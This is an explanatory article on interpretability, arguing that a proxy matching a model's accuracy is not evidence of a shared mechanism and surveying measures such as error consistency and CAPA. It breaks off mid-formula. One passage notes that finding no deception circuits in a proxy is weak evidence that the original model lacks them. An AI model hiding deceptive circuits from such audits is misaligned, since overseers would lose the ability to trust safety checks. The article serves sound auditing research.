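# When matching task accuracy is not evidence of a matching mechanism

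## What interpretability methods compare and why accuracy is the usual check

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of weights, and nobody writes down what those weights compute. The network is usually too large to read directly, so researchers often study something simpler in its place, such as a small classifier, a sparse dictionary of features or a cut-down part of the network. The network being explained is the *original model*, and whatever stands in for all or part of it is a *proxy*. Researchers usually judge a proxy by a score, most often *accuracy* (the share of inputs a system answers correctly, judged against the true labels) or a similar measure.

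Two sorting programs show what such a score can miss. Both start with the list [5, 2, 4, 1]. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, producing [5], then [2, 5], then [2, 4, 5], and finally [1, 2, 4, 5]. Merge sort splits the list into single numbers, combines neighbours into the ordered pairs [2, 5] and [1, 4], and then combines the pairs into [1, 2, 4, 5]. The two programs return the same result for any other list too, but their intermediate steps differ here, since only insertion sort produces [2, 4, 5] and only merge sort produces [1, 4]. Someone who sees only the finished lists cannot tell the programs apart, however many lists they try.

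Neural networks can differ in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this the proxy fidelity problem. A proxy may reproduce the original model's behaviour and still contain features and circuits that the original lacks.

Cognitive psychologists faced this problem earlier because they cannot directly inspect the programs they attribute to the mind. As *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* puts it, when two programs behave identically, evidence for one over the other has to be indirect evidence about the states between input and output. Timing is one source (insertion sort, for example, is very quick on a list that is already in order), and *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* also lists errors and intermediate states. Timing helps little with a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models,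 because it runs every token through the same number of layers. But researchers who study neural networks have a large advantage over psychologists because they can read any internal value, overwrite it and observe the effect.

A system's *mechanism* is the set of intermediate quantities it computes and how each depends on the others. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, take a similar definition from the study of causality, where a causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables of a model into others. They also warn that researchers use "mechanistic" in several senses, and that the broader technical sense covers any look at a model's internals, with or without a causal claim.

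The comparison also depends on the level of detail. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) first describes a third sorting method, bubble sort, as a causal model with variables for its intermediate steps. It then merges those variables in stages until only a map from unsorted lists to sorted ones remains. At that level all correct sorting programs are the same, so anyone who claims that two systems share a mechanism has to say which intermediate quantities they share.

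### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

At each token position the network keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. Every component reads from this stream and adds its own output back to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ performs the update

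$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has joined it. The final vector is therefore a sum: the starting vector plus everything that any component has added along the way. That is what makes it possible to ask how much a single component contributed.

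The attention part of a layer consists of several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. The *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) applies a nonlinear transformation to each position's vector separately. GPT-2 small, the language model used in many of the experiments on this subject, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

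At the end, the network turns the last vector into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the correct token's logit minus a wrong token's logit. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 0 means the two tokens are equally likely, and a difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct one.

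*Ablation* means replacing a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input to see what the network does without it. The choice of replacement affects the result. For example, the component may never output zero in normal use, and later components may depend on its usual average.

### The indirect object identification task

Many experiments on the inner workings of language models use one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this task to study GPT-2 small. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

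Three steps solve the task: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The task suits interpretability work because the answer is a single token, the wrong answer is known in advance, and the sentences vary only in controlled ways. It also allows careful ablation. Wang and colleagues replaced a component's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes information about which name is correct.

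Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on IOI at about 80%. Even on a task this small, accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer. The two figures are hard to compare because the 99.3% considers only the two names, and a third word may still outrank both.

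### The proxies and their usual scores

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a linear one, that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations at one place in the original model. Researchers train it on labelled examples and report its accuracy on examples they held back. The labels describe the input, so the original model's answers do not affect the score. A high score establishes *decodability*, meaning that the property can be predicted from the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

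A *sparse autoencoder* takes in an activation vector $h$ and puts out an approximate copy $\hat{h}$. In between, it rewrites the vector as a much longer list $z$ in which only a few entries differ from zero, in the hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise. In its standard form, training minimises $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the copying error plus a penalty that pushes entries towards zero. The simplest score is the copying error. A second one comes from putting the copy back into the original model in place of the real activations and measuring the model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. Barez and colleagues give the usual formula for the share of the loss that the copy recovers:

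$$\frac{L_{\text{copy}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, ablating the activations raises it to 8.0, and substituting the copy gives 3.5. The recovered share is then 0.9.

*Transcoders* resemble sparse autoencoders but replace a computation instead of a single vector. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, also using a long list with few active entries. Researchers score it in the same two ways, by how closely it matches the layer's true output and by how well the model performs when the transcoder replaces the layer.

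A *distilled student* is a second, usually smaller network that developers train on the outputs of the original model, its "teacher". It takes the same inputs and produces the same kind of output, and its usual score is accuracy on a test set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a similar kind of model called a surrogate, which is a decision tree, a list of rules or some other readable model trained to approximate a teacher.

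A *circuit* is a subset of the model's own components and the connections between them. It takes the ordinary input and produces logits. To test it, researchers ablate the components outside it and usually measure how well the model still performs the task. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. With the other heads ablated, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of its full value.

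### Three claims a proxy can support

Someone who presents a proxy may be claiming that it performs the task, that it predicts the original model's answers, or that it computes those answers in the same way. Accuracy directly measures only task performance. Testing whether the proxy predicts the original model's answers requires measuring *agreement*, the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong. Showing that they compute answers in the same way requires evidence about the intermediate quantities between input and answer.

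*Faithful to What?* (2025) reports experiments with linear surrogates for neural networks on regression tasks, where the output is a number. In several settings, the surrogate followed the network's outputs closely but predicted the true values less well than the network did, and in some cases less well than a linear model fitted directly to the data. Such a surrogate reproduces much of the network's output but explains little about why the network is accurate.

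Two models can also agree on answers but differ in what drives them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, they correlated the log-odds of yes versus no, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and correlated the resulting shifts. The median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the shifts. Much of the agreement on answers came from both models favoring the correct one. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o, the squared correlation for answers was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 on those whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was "false". Accounting for the correct answer also narrowed the gap between answers and shifts, and on questions that both models got right, the shifts correlated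 more strongly than the answers. Nobody built these models to imitate one another, so a purpose-made proxy might do better, but the result still gives a reason to measure agreement on answers and agreement on shifts separately.

The IOI task has the same ambiguity. A model could pick the name that occurs only once or the name that is not the subject of the last clause. These rules always give the same answer on the standard sentences, so no score on those sentences can show which one a model follows. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary, the correct answer, a second time, GPT-2 small ranked John above Mary 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the standard sentences. Adding another mention of John instead gave 0.4%. A model that followed the subject rule would have kept answering "Mary".

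Even perfect agreement between two models does not show that they share a mechanism. The strictest surrogates in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* must give the same output as the teacher on every input in the domain of interest. Insertion sort and merge sort meet that standard for each other, although they sort in different ways. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) put the point in terms of causal inference. Observing that things occur together does not justify claims about what would change under an intervention. An accuracy score on a fixed test set is an observation. Stronger tests compare the proxy with the original model on inputs the original gets wrong, on edited inputs, and under interventions on internal values.

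How much this matters depends on what people want from the proxy. Matching task performance may be enough if they only need a cheaper system that does the same job, but a safety audit also depends on the mechanism. Barez and colleagues consider researchers who search a proxy for circuits that produce deception and find none. Unless the proxy shares the original model's mechanism, this is only weak evidence that the original model has no such circuits.

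### Why accuracy became the usual check

Accuracy is the usual check for mostly practical reasons, the most obvious being that it takes less computation. Scoring outputs takes one run of the model per input and a comparison with a reference answer, while interventions require more runs. Wang and colleagues wanted to test whether their circuit and the full model would still behave alike when they removed the same parts from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so they could only test a sample.

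Researchers can also use a task score to compare very different methods on one scale. They judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, and circuits by how much of a behaviour the circuits preserve. Barez and colleagues find no widely accepted benchmark that covers both. Machine learning researchers already report accuracy and loss and know how to interpret them.

Accuracy is also easy to check because the program that generates an IOI sentence supplies the correct name. There is no such answer key for the intermediate quantities inside GPT-2 small. Researchers can build toy networks whose mechanism they know in advance, but for networks trained on ordinary text, it is still an open question whether there is a single correct description to check against.

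For many commercial models, outsiders have little choice but to rely on accuracy. Chlenski and colleagues point out that the interfaces to most widely used language models provide, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. They had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because those interfaces don't provide even these probabilities.

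## What a preserved or improved accuracy score can show

When two systems answer the same questions, their accuracies limit how often they can disagree. These limits follow from arithmetic, so they hold however the systems produce their answers.

### How much agreement two accuracies guarantee

Let $e$ be the original model's error rate and $f$ the proxy's, on a test where every input has exactly one correct answer. Where both systems are right they give the same answer, so they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Such inputs make up at most $e+f$ of the total. A gap between the two scores, on the other hand, has to come from inputs that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, so the systems disagree on at least $|e-f|$. Together,

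$$|e-f| \;\le\; \text{disagreement} \;\le\; \min(1,\; e+f).$$

Two systems that are each 99% accurate on the same inputs must agree on at least 98% of them, so reporting at least 98% agreement adds no information beyond the two accuracies.

At lower accuracies, equally accurate classifiers can differ widely in how often they disagree. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a version of the upper limit on disagreement and give an example that reaches it. Four simple classifiers sort the same 100 points into two classes. Each gets a different group of 25 points wrong, so any two of them disagree on 50 points. Marx and colleagues also used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, to search for the classifiers that disagreed most with the most accurate one. They found one that was only 1% less accurate but gave a different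 prediction for over 17% of the people, which is a worst case because of how they searched.

Two networks with error rate $e$ can disagree at any rate from 0 to $2e$, and pairs that weren't selected for disagreement tend to fall near the middle of that range. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) compares pairs of image classifiers that have the same architecture but were trained separately, and reports that they disagreed at a rate about equal to their error rate.

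Accuracy also distorts comparisons between proxies. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. The 75% model therefore looks like the better copy of the 95% model, even though neither was trained to copy it.

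### Equal scores with different answers

Developers who compress a language model, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits, usually cite preserved accuracy as evidence that the model has changed little. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that many answers change even when the score does not. They call these changes "flips". Some answers go from right to wrong and a similar number go from wrong to right, so they cancel in the average.

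Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its original on a single task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, yet some items had changed in 128 of them, and the median share of changed items across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

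Most of these comparisons involve volunteers' compressions of models from 2023, and exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on small tests. Newer compressed models from one vendor changed far fewer items (a median of 4.8%), but that was still about five times the median change in accuracy. The counts also leave out items on which the two models give different wrong answers, so the models may disagree more often than the counts show.

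A statistical test that finds no significant difference in accuracy doesn't help much either, because a small test may miss a real difference. Singh recommends declaring in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, and testing whether the true difference is smaller. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, showing that two accuracies are within 2 points takes about 2,164 questions at typical rates of change, and showing that they are within 1 point takes 8,656. None of the 16 published equivalence claims in Singh's audit came with a declared margin. Even a claim that met this standard would cover only the average score, and individual answers could still differ.

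### Why a higher score means different answers

Suppose the original model is right on 90% of inputs and the proxy on 94%. Out of 1,000 inputs, the original gets 100 wrong and the proxy 60. Even if all 60 of the proxy's errors fall among the original's 100, the proxy answers the other 40 correctly. It therefore corrects at least 4 of every 10 original errors, and error agreement, the share of the original's errors on which both systems give the same answer, is at most 60%. In general, when $f$ is smaller than $e$,

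$$\text{error agreement} \;\le\; \frac{f}{e}.$$

The proxy reaches this limit only if every wrong answer it gives is the one the original gave for the same input. In practice, error agreement is likely to be lower.

| Original accuracy | Proxy accuracy | Possible agreement on all inputs | Highest possible error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 90% | 94% | 84–96% | 60% |
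| 99% | 99% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98.5–99.5% | 50% |

In the last row, the proxy agrees with the original on almost every input and still corrects at least half of the original's errors. The same reasoning applies to a distilled student that beats its teacher, which Stanton and colleagues point out can happen only if the student fails to match the teacher. It also applies to a circuit that outscores the full model.

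The argument assumes that both systems answered the same inputs under the same scoring rule. But Singh found public leaderboard results in which the original and the compressed model had answered different sets of questions. Singh also rescored the same text from a model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer. Reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

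A real improvement in accuracy proves that the proxy's outputs differ from the neural network's on some inputs, but the two may still share part of their mechanism. For example, an insertion sort program will sort more lists correctly on a working computer than on a faulty one that occasionally garbles a number, though it follows the same steps on both. A proxy could likewise improve on a network by leaving out a source of noise and keeping the rest of the computation.

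### Rank reduction, a simplification that raised accuracy

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, reported a case that may be of this kind. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), simplifies one weight matrix in a trained transformer and does no further training. Any matrix $W$ is a sum of simple components,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of each component. LASER keeps the components with the largest singular values and deletes the others. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of layer, matrix and number of components, chose the one with the highest accuracy on 20% of the data, and reported results on the remaining 80%.

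They expected deletions to do little harm at best, since earlier work on removing weights had left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Instead, accuracy often rose, mostly when they simplified MLP matrices in later layers. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions such as a named person's mother tongue, the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J rose from 13.1% to 24.0%. Its accuracy at predicting a person's gender from a short biography rose from 70.9% to 97.5%. But on HotPotQA, another question-answering dataset, its accuracy fell slightly, from 19.6% to 19.5%.

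In the biography result, GPT-J's error rate fell from 29.1% to 2.5%, so error agreement between the original and simplified models is at most 2.5/29.1, or about 9%. On CounterFact the bound is much weaker, at 87%, because both versions are wrong most of the time.

Sharma and colleagues describe LASER as a kind of denoising, and several of their findings support this. As they deleted more components on CounterFact, the set of correctly answered questions only grew, whereas compression usually makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. On the questions that LASER corrected, the original model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the small components, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language. They suggest that the small components hold answers that conflict with the one in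 the large components, and that combining them produces a generic word. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a related explanation: the generic words come from learned associations between words that often follow each other, and deleting components weakens these associations.

The deletions also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text from its training data. Its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) rose from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. But among questions it had already answered correctly, the share for which it got every paraphrase right rose by about 25 percentage points. *Compress to Impress* (2025) replaces much of the method's slow search with a calculation on 100 examples that picks out promising matrices.

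Single-step LASER changes only one of the original model's weight matrices, so a large part of the computation probably survives. But the deleted components affected the original model's answers, and an explanation based only on the simplified model would leave out why GPT-J so often answered "the".

### How strongly a preserved score supports a shared mechanism

If two systems both have high accuracy on a task, their outputs must largely match, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls behavioural faithfulness. High accuracy is strong evidence of explanatory faithfulness (the same steps) only if a system with different steps could not easily have got the same score.

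The standard way to assess whether an accuracy result is evidence of a shared mechanism is to compare how probable the result would be if the proxy shares the mechanism with how probable it would be if the proxy does not. According to the law of likelihood, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, the result supports whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

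Suppose a proxy with the same mechanism would pass an accuracy test 95% of the time, and a proxy with a different mechanism would pass 80% of the time. A pass is then about 1.2 times as likely under a shared mechanism. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, a pass would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to 54%. A failure would be stronger evidence, because it is four times as likely under a different mechanism (20% against 5%), and it would lower the probability of a shared mechanism to 20%.

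Now suppose that a second test passes 90% of proxies with the same mechanism but only 10% of those with a different one. The ratio is 9, so a pass raises the probability that the mechanism is the same from 50% to 90%. Proxies with the same mechanism are slightly less likely to pass this test than the first, but a pass is much better evidence because proxies with a different mechanism seldom pass.

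Repeating the weak test on similar benchmarks is a poor substitute for running a stronger one. Ten passes would give a combined ratio of about 5.6 if the tests were independent, but a proxy that solves one benchmark using a different mechanism will probably solve similar ones too.

*Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) sets a comparable requirement from a different school of statistics. Data count as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. In the invented example, when the mechanism is different, the first test detects the difference 20% of the time and the second detects it 90% of the time.

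"A different mechanism" covers many possibilities, and a preserved accuracy score is much better evidence against some than others. A system that guesses at random has almost no chance of matching an original model's 95% accuracy, so a preserved score almost rules out guessing. It does little to rule out another competent network that solves the task differently, which is usually the alternative that matters.

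A preserved score is weak evidence of a matching mechanism when a system with a different mechanism would easily score as well. This often happens because the task is saturated, meaning that most competent systems score close to 100%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compare image-recognition networks with people in *Beyond accuracy*, and they consider other measures most needed when accuracy is saturated.

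A proxy can also score well because it was trained on the true labels, which raises its accuracy whether or not it resembles the original model. Distillation often trains a model to match both the teacher's outputs and the labels. Stanton and colleagues gave the labels zero weight in their main experiments for this reason. Selecting for accuracy has a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues chose each LASER setting for its accuracy, so a good score was likely.

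A control can show how easily other systems pass the same test. For distillation, Stanton and colleagues train a second student in the same way, but from an independent teacher. If this student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general competence at the task. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the controls included partly random dictionaries, some of which scored surprisingly close to fully trained ones.

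Finally, the test set may be too much like the training set. A proxy can then rely on a regularity that holds in both but that the original model ignores. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports how much this can matter for probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In ordinary cross-validation, which tests on held-back parts of the same data, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.01. When the researchers trained on 28 datasets and tested on a 29th, leaving out each in turn, it was between 0.25 and 0.30. Accuracy depended more on which dataset they left out than on which type of probe they used.

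### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers can check this kind of inference directly if they know which system produced the data. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) does this for a method that cognitive scientists use to find which neural network represents images most like people do. Participants see three pictures and choose the odd one out. The scientists fit a linear transformation to each network's activations to predict these choices as well as possible, and treat the network that predicts best as the best model of human vision.

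Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices and adjusted the randomness of each network's choices to match the variability of human answers. Then they picked one network, used it to generate artificial choices, and fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch. The method succeeded if the network that had generated the data predicted choices about images outside the training set better than the other 19 did. They used 30 random samples for each of the 20 networks, for a total of 600 simulations per dataset size.

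Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. The method identified it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training choices and less than 50% with 100,000. Even with 4.2 million, its success rate stayed below 80%, so the best predictor was the wrong network in more than one simulation in five.

This task has no true labels, so the score measures how well a candidate predicts the answers of the system under study. This is a more direct comparison than task accuracy, yet the wrong network still scored highest. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the test images were new. Differences in the number of adjustable parameters did not explain the errors either, since recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan gave every network the same number.

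The errors were systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly came first on data that other networks had generated, so its wins are weaker evidence than those of a network that seldom comes first by mistake. With ten more networks in the comparison, recovery levelled off near 70%. Identifying only the type of training behind the data (labelled images, unlabelled images, or images paired with text) succeeded 73.7% of the time.

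Much of the difficulty in telling networks apart comes from fitting a flexible transformation, which brings each network's predictions closer to the data and so raises its score. When Avitan and Golan restricted the transformation, they could identify the right network more reliably, but the networks predicted human choices less well. On the real human data, the most flexible version brought several networks close to the highest achievable score, and no single network was significantly better than all the others.

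The exact rates depend on the 20 networks and on this one task. The simulations were also easier than real research in one respect, because the correct answer was always among the candidates. Someone who compares several proxies for a language model can't assume that any of them shares the model's mechanism, including the one that scores highest.

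## Comparing answers on the inputs the original model gets wrong

Any system that adds 47 and 38 correctly answers 85, so that answer reveals little about how the system works. A wrong answer depends on the system. One that doesn't carry the one answers 75, and one that rounds both numbers to the nearest ten answers 90. If the original model and a proxy both answer 75, that is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than if both answer 85, because a proxy with a different mechanism would probably not have answered 75.

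Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to use the same strategy. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, use different strategies but make no errors that could tell them apart. Errors that differ from the original model's can therefore be strong evidence against a proxy, but similar errors could still have other explanations.

### Scoring the overlap in errors

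The researcher runs the original model and the proxy on the same inputs, records every answer, and splits the inputs into those the original model got right and those it got wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing this split once and using it for every proxy. The researcher then computes agreement separately in each part, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and attaches an uncertainty interval.

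High overall agreement can hide a poor match on errors. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, several circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced at least 97% of GPT-2 small's correct choices but fewer than half of its errors. They also warn against reporting only the gap between these two agreement rates, since a proxy can narrow it by matching the original model less often on the inputs that model answers correctly.

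The usual correction for chance is *error consistency*, written $\kappa$ (kappa). Social scientists had long used kappa to measure agreement between human raters, and in 2020 Geirhos and colleagues applied it to the errors of neural networks and people. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the observed share of inputs on which the two systems are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p$ and $q$ and their errors fall independently, the expected share is

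$$c_{\text{exp}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the systems are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs, and 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance predicts. A negative value means their errors overlap less than chance predicts.

Suppose the original model and two proxies are each right on 900 of 1,000 inputs. The expected share is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ for either proxy. Proxy A shares 80 of the original model's 100 errors. Each of the two systems also makes 20 errors that the other avoids, so they differ on 40 inputs and match on 960. The observed share is 0.96, and

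$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.78.$$

Proxy B shares only 10 errors with the original model. It differs from the original on 180 inputs, so the observed share is 0.82 and $\kappa$ is 0. A proxy that errs at random on 10% of inputs would also share about 10 of the original's 100 errors. The two proxies have the same accuracy, but only A tends to fail where the original model fails.

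Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, $\kappa$ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other if it answered independently the rest of the time. Copying a response here means matching only whether it is right or wrong. Proxy A behaves like a system that copies 78% of the time.

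Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to test CORnet-S, an image-recognition network designed to resemble the primate visual system. At the time, it led a benchmark of similarity to the brain. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, its average $\kappa$ with human observers was 0.066. The average was 0.068 for ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and 0.331 between people. The two networks had a $\kappa$ of 0.711 with each other, so CORnet-S's errors were much more like ResNet-50's than like a person's.

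### Which wrong answer the proxy gives

Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right. On a multiple-choice test, proxy A could choose a different wrong option from the original model on all 80 questions they both get wrong and still score 0.78.

Error agreement, also called *exact error agreement*, is stricter because it counts only identical wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest also reporting how often the proxy gives any wrong answer on the original model's errors. If a proxy is wrong on 80% of those errors but gives the same wrong answer on only 30%, it fails on most of the same inputs but usually gives a different wrong answer. The two rates are always equal on tasks with only two possible answers, such as IOI when researchers compare just the two names.

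Exact error agreement needs its own correction for chance, because two systems that are both wrong will sometimes pick the same option by luck. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that makes this correction and also uses the probabilities behind each answer. Its observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the set of questions $D$:

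$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities the models give to option $o$ on question $x$. For the expected agreement, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the models' average probabilities for the correct option. Independent models would spread the remainder evenly over the wrong options, so with $k$ options per question

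$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}.$$

CAPA then combines the two in the same way as $\kappa$. If only the answers are available, researchers can give the chosen option a probability of 1. On questions with two options, this version equals $\kappa$. The table applies this version to the worked example, assuming four options per question.

| Proxy | Errors shared with the original | Same wrong option | Kappa | Error agreement | CAPA (answers only) |
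|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always the same mistake | 80 | 80 | 0.78 | 80% | 0.79 |
| A, often the same mistake | 80 | 60 | 0.78 | 60% | 0.68 |
| A, never the same mistake | 80 | 0 | 0.78 | 0% | 0.36 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 0.00 | 3% | 0.00 |

Even the version of proxy A that never makes the same mistake as the original has a CAPA of 0.36, because it is right on most of the inputs that the original gets right. A high CAPA therefore can't replace a separate figure for errors.

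Comparing probabilities instead of top answers helps when two options are nearly tied. Goel and colleagues give the example of one model that splits its probability 49% to 51% between two options and another that splits it 51% to 49%. Their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost the same. But because CAPA measures agreement between random draws from each model's probabilities, an exact copy of a model does not necessarily score 1. For example, if a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 on every question, its observed and expected agreement with itself are both 0.82, so its CAPA is 0. It is therefore better to compare a proxy's score with the score the original model gets against itself than with 1.

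Other measures use only the inputs that both systems get wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) introduced misclassification agreement, a kappa calculated on the wrong classes the two systems chose. It distinguishes making the same mistake from failing on the same inputs, but it leaves out every input that the original model gets wrong and the proxy gets right.

### Unequal accuracies and small samples

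Klein and colleagues describe several weaknesses of $\kappa$. If both systems are perfect, the expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero. If only one is perfect, $\kappa$ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy. Researchers can face this problem on the simple tasks that interpretability work favors. Zhang and colleagues left out a well-known task about comparing years because earlier work had reported 100% accuracy on it, so there were no errors to reproduce.

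Differences in accuracy also limit how high $\kappa$ can go. For the earlier pair, where the original model is 90% accurate and the proxy 94%, the maximum is about 0.73. If the proxy is 99% accurate, the maximum is about 0.17. This makes it hard to compare proxies with different accuracies, because a proxy's $\kappa$ may be low because it makes fewer errors or because it makes them on different inputs.

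Klein and colleagues recommend using a test set on which the reference system is right exactly half the time. The expected agreement is then 0.5 for any proxy, and $\kappa$ again equals the share of copied responses. A researcher who can easily generate inputs can build such a set by running the original model on them and keeping equal numbers of successes and errors.

Uncertainty is a more common problem. Klein and colleagues estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test inputs, with replacement, keep each pair of answers together and recalculate $\kappa$. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form a 95% confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, and wider for systems that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They advise using at least 1,000 inputs and aiming for about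 75% accuracy, and no more than 90%.

Uncertainty in these comparisons affects rankings most. When Klein and colleagues added intervals to a published comparison of 52 vision models with people, the main finding still held that people's errors resemble other people's errors more than models' errors do. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking.

The precision of an estimate of exact error agreement depends more on the number of errors than on the size of the test. If a proxy reproduces 80 of 100 errors, a standard 95% interval runs from 71% to 87%. If it reproduces 8 of 10, the interval runs from 49% to 94%, even if the test contains thousands of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues dropped two tasks on which their models had made only seven and five errors. For IOI, they ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts to collect 884 errors, then tested the circuits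 on all 884 and on a sample of 10,000 prompts the model had answered correctly.

### Fragile answers and margin matching

A proxy can fail to reproduce many of the original model's errors even if it has the right mechanism. A mostly accurate model tends to give correct answers by a large *margin* (the gap between the highest logit and the second highest), so when it gives a wrong answer, the margin is often small. Small differences between the proxy and the original can then change the answer.

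*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that an answer can change only if its margin is no larger than the change in the winning logit plus the largest change in any other logit. If a proxy's logits are always within 1 of the original's, an answer with a margin of 3 cannot change, but one with a margin of 0.5 might.

The effect is easy to measure in compressed models. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines this in reward models, which score the answers of other models. If compression adds random noise of typical size $\sigma$ to a margin $m$, the probability that the decision changes is

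$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

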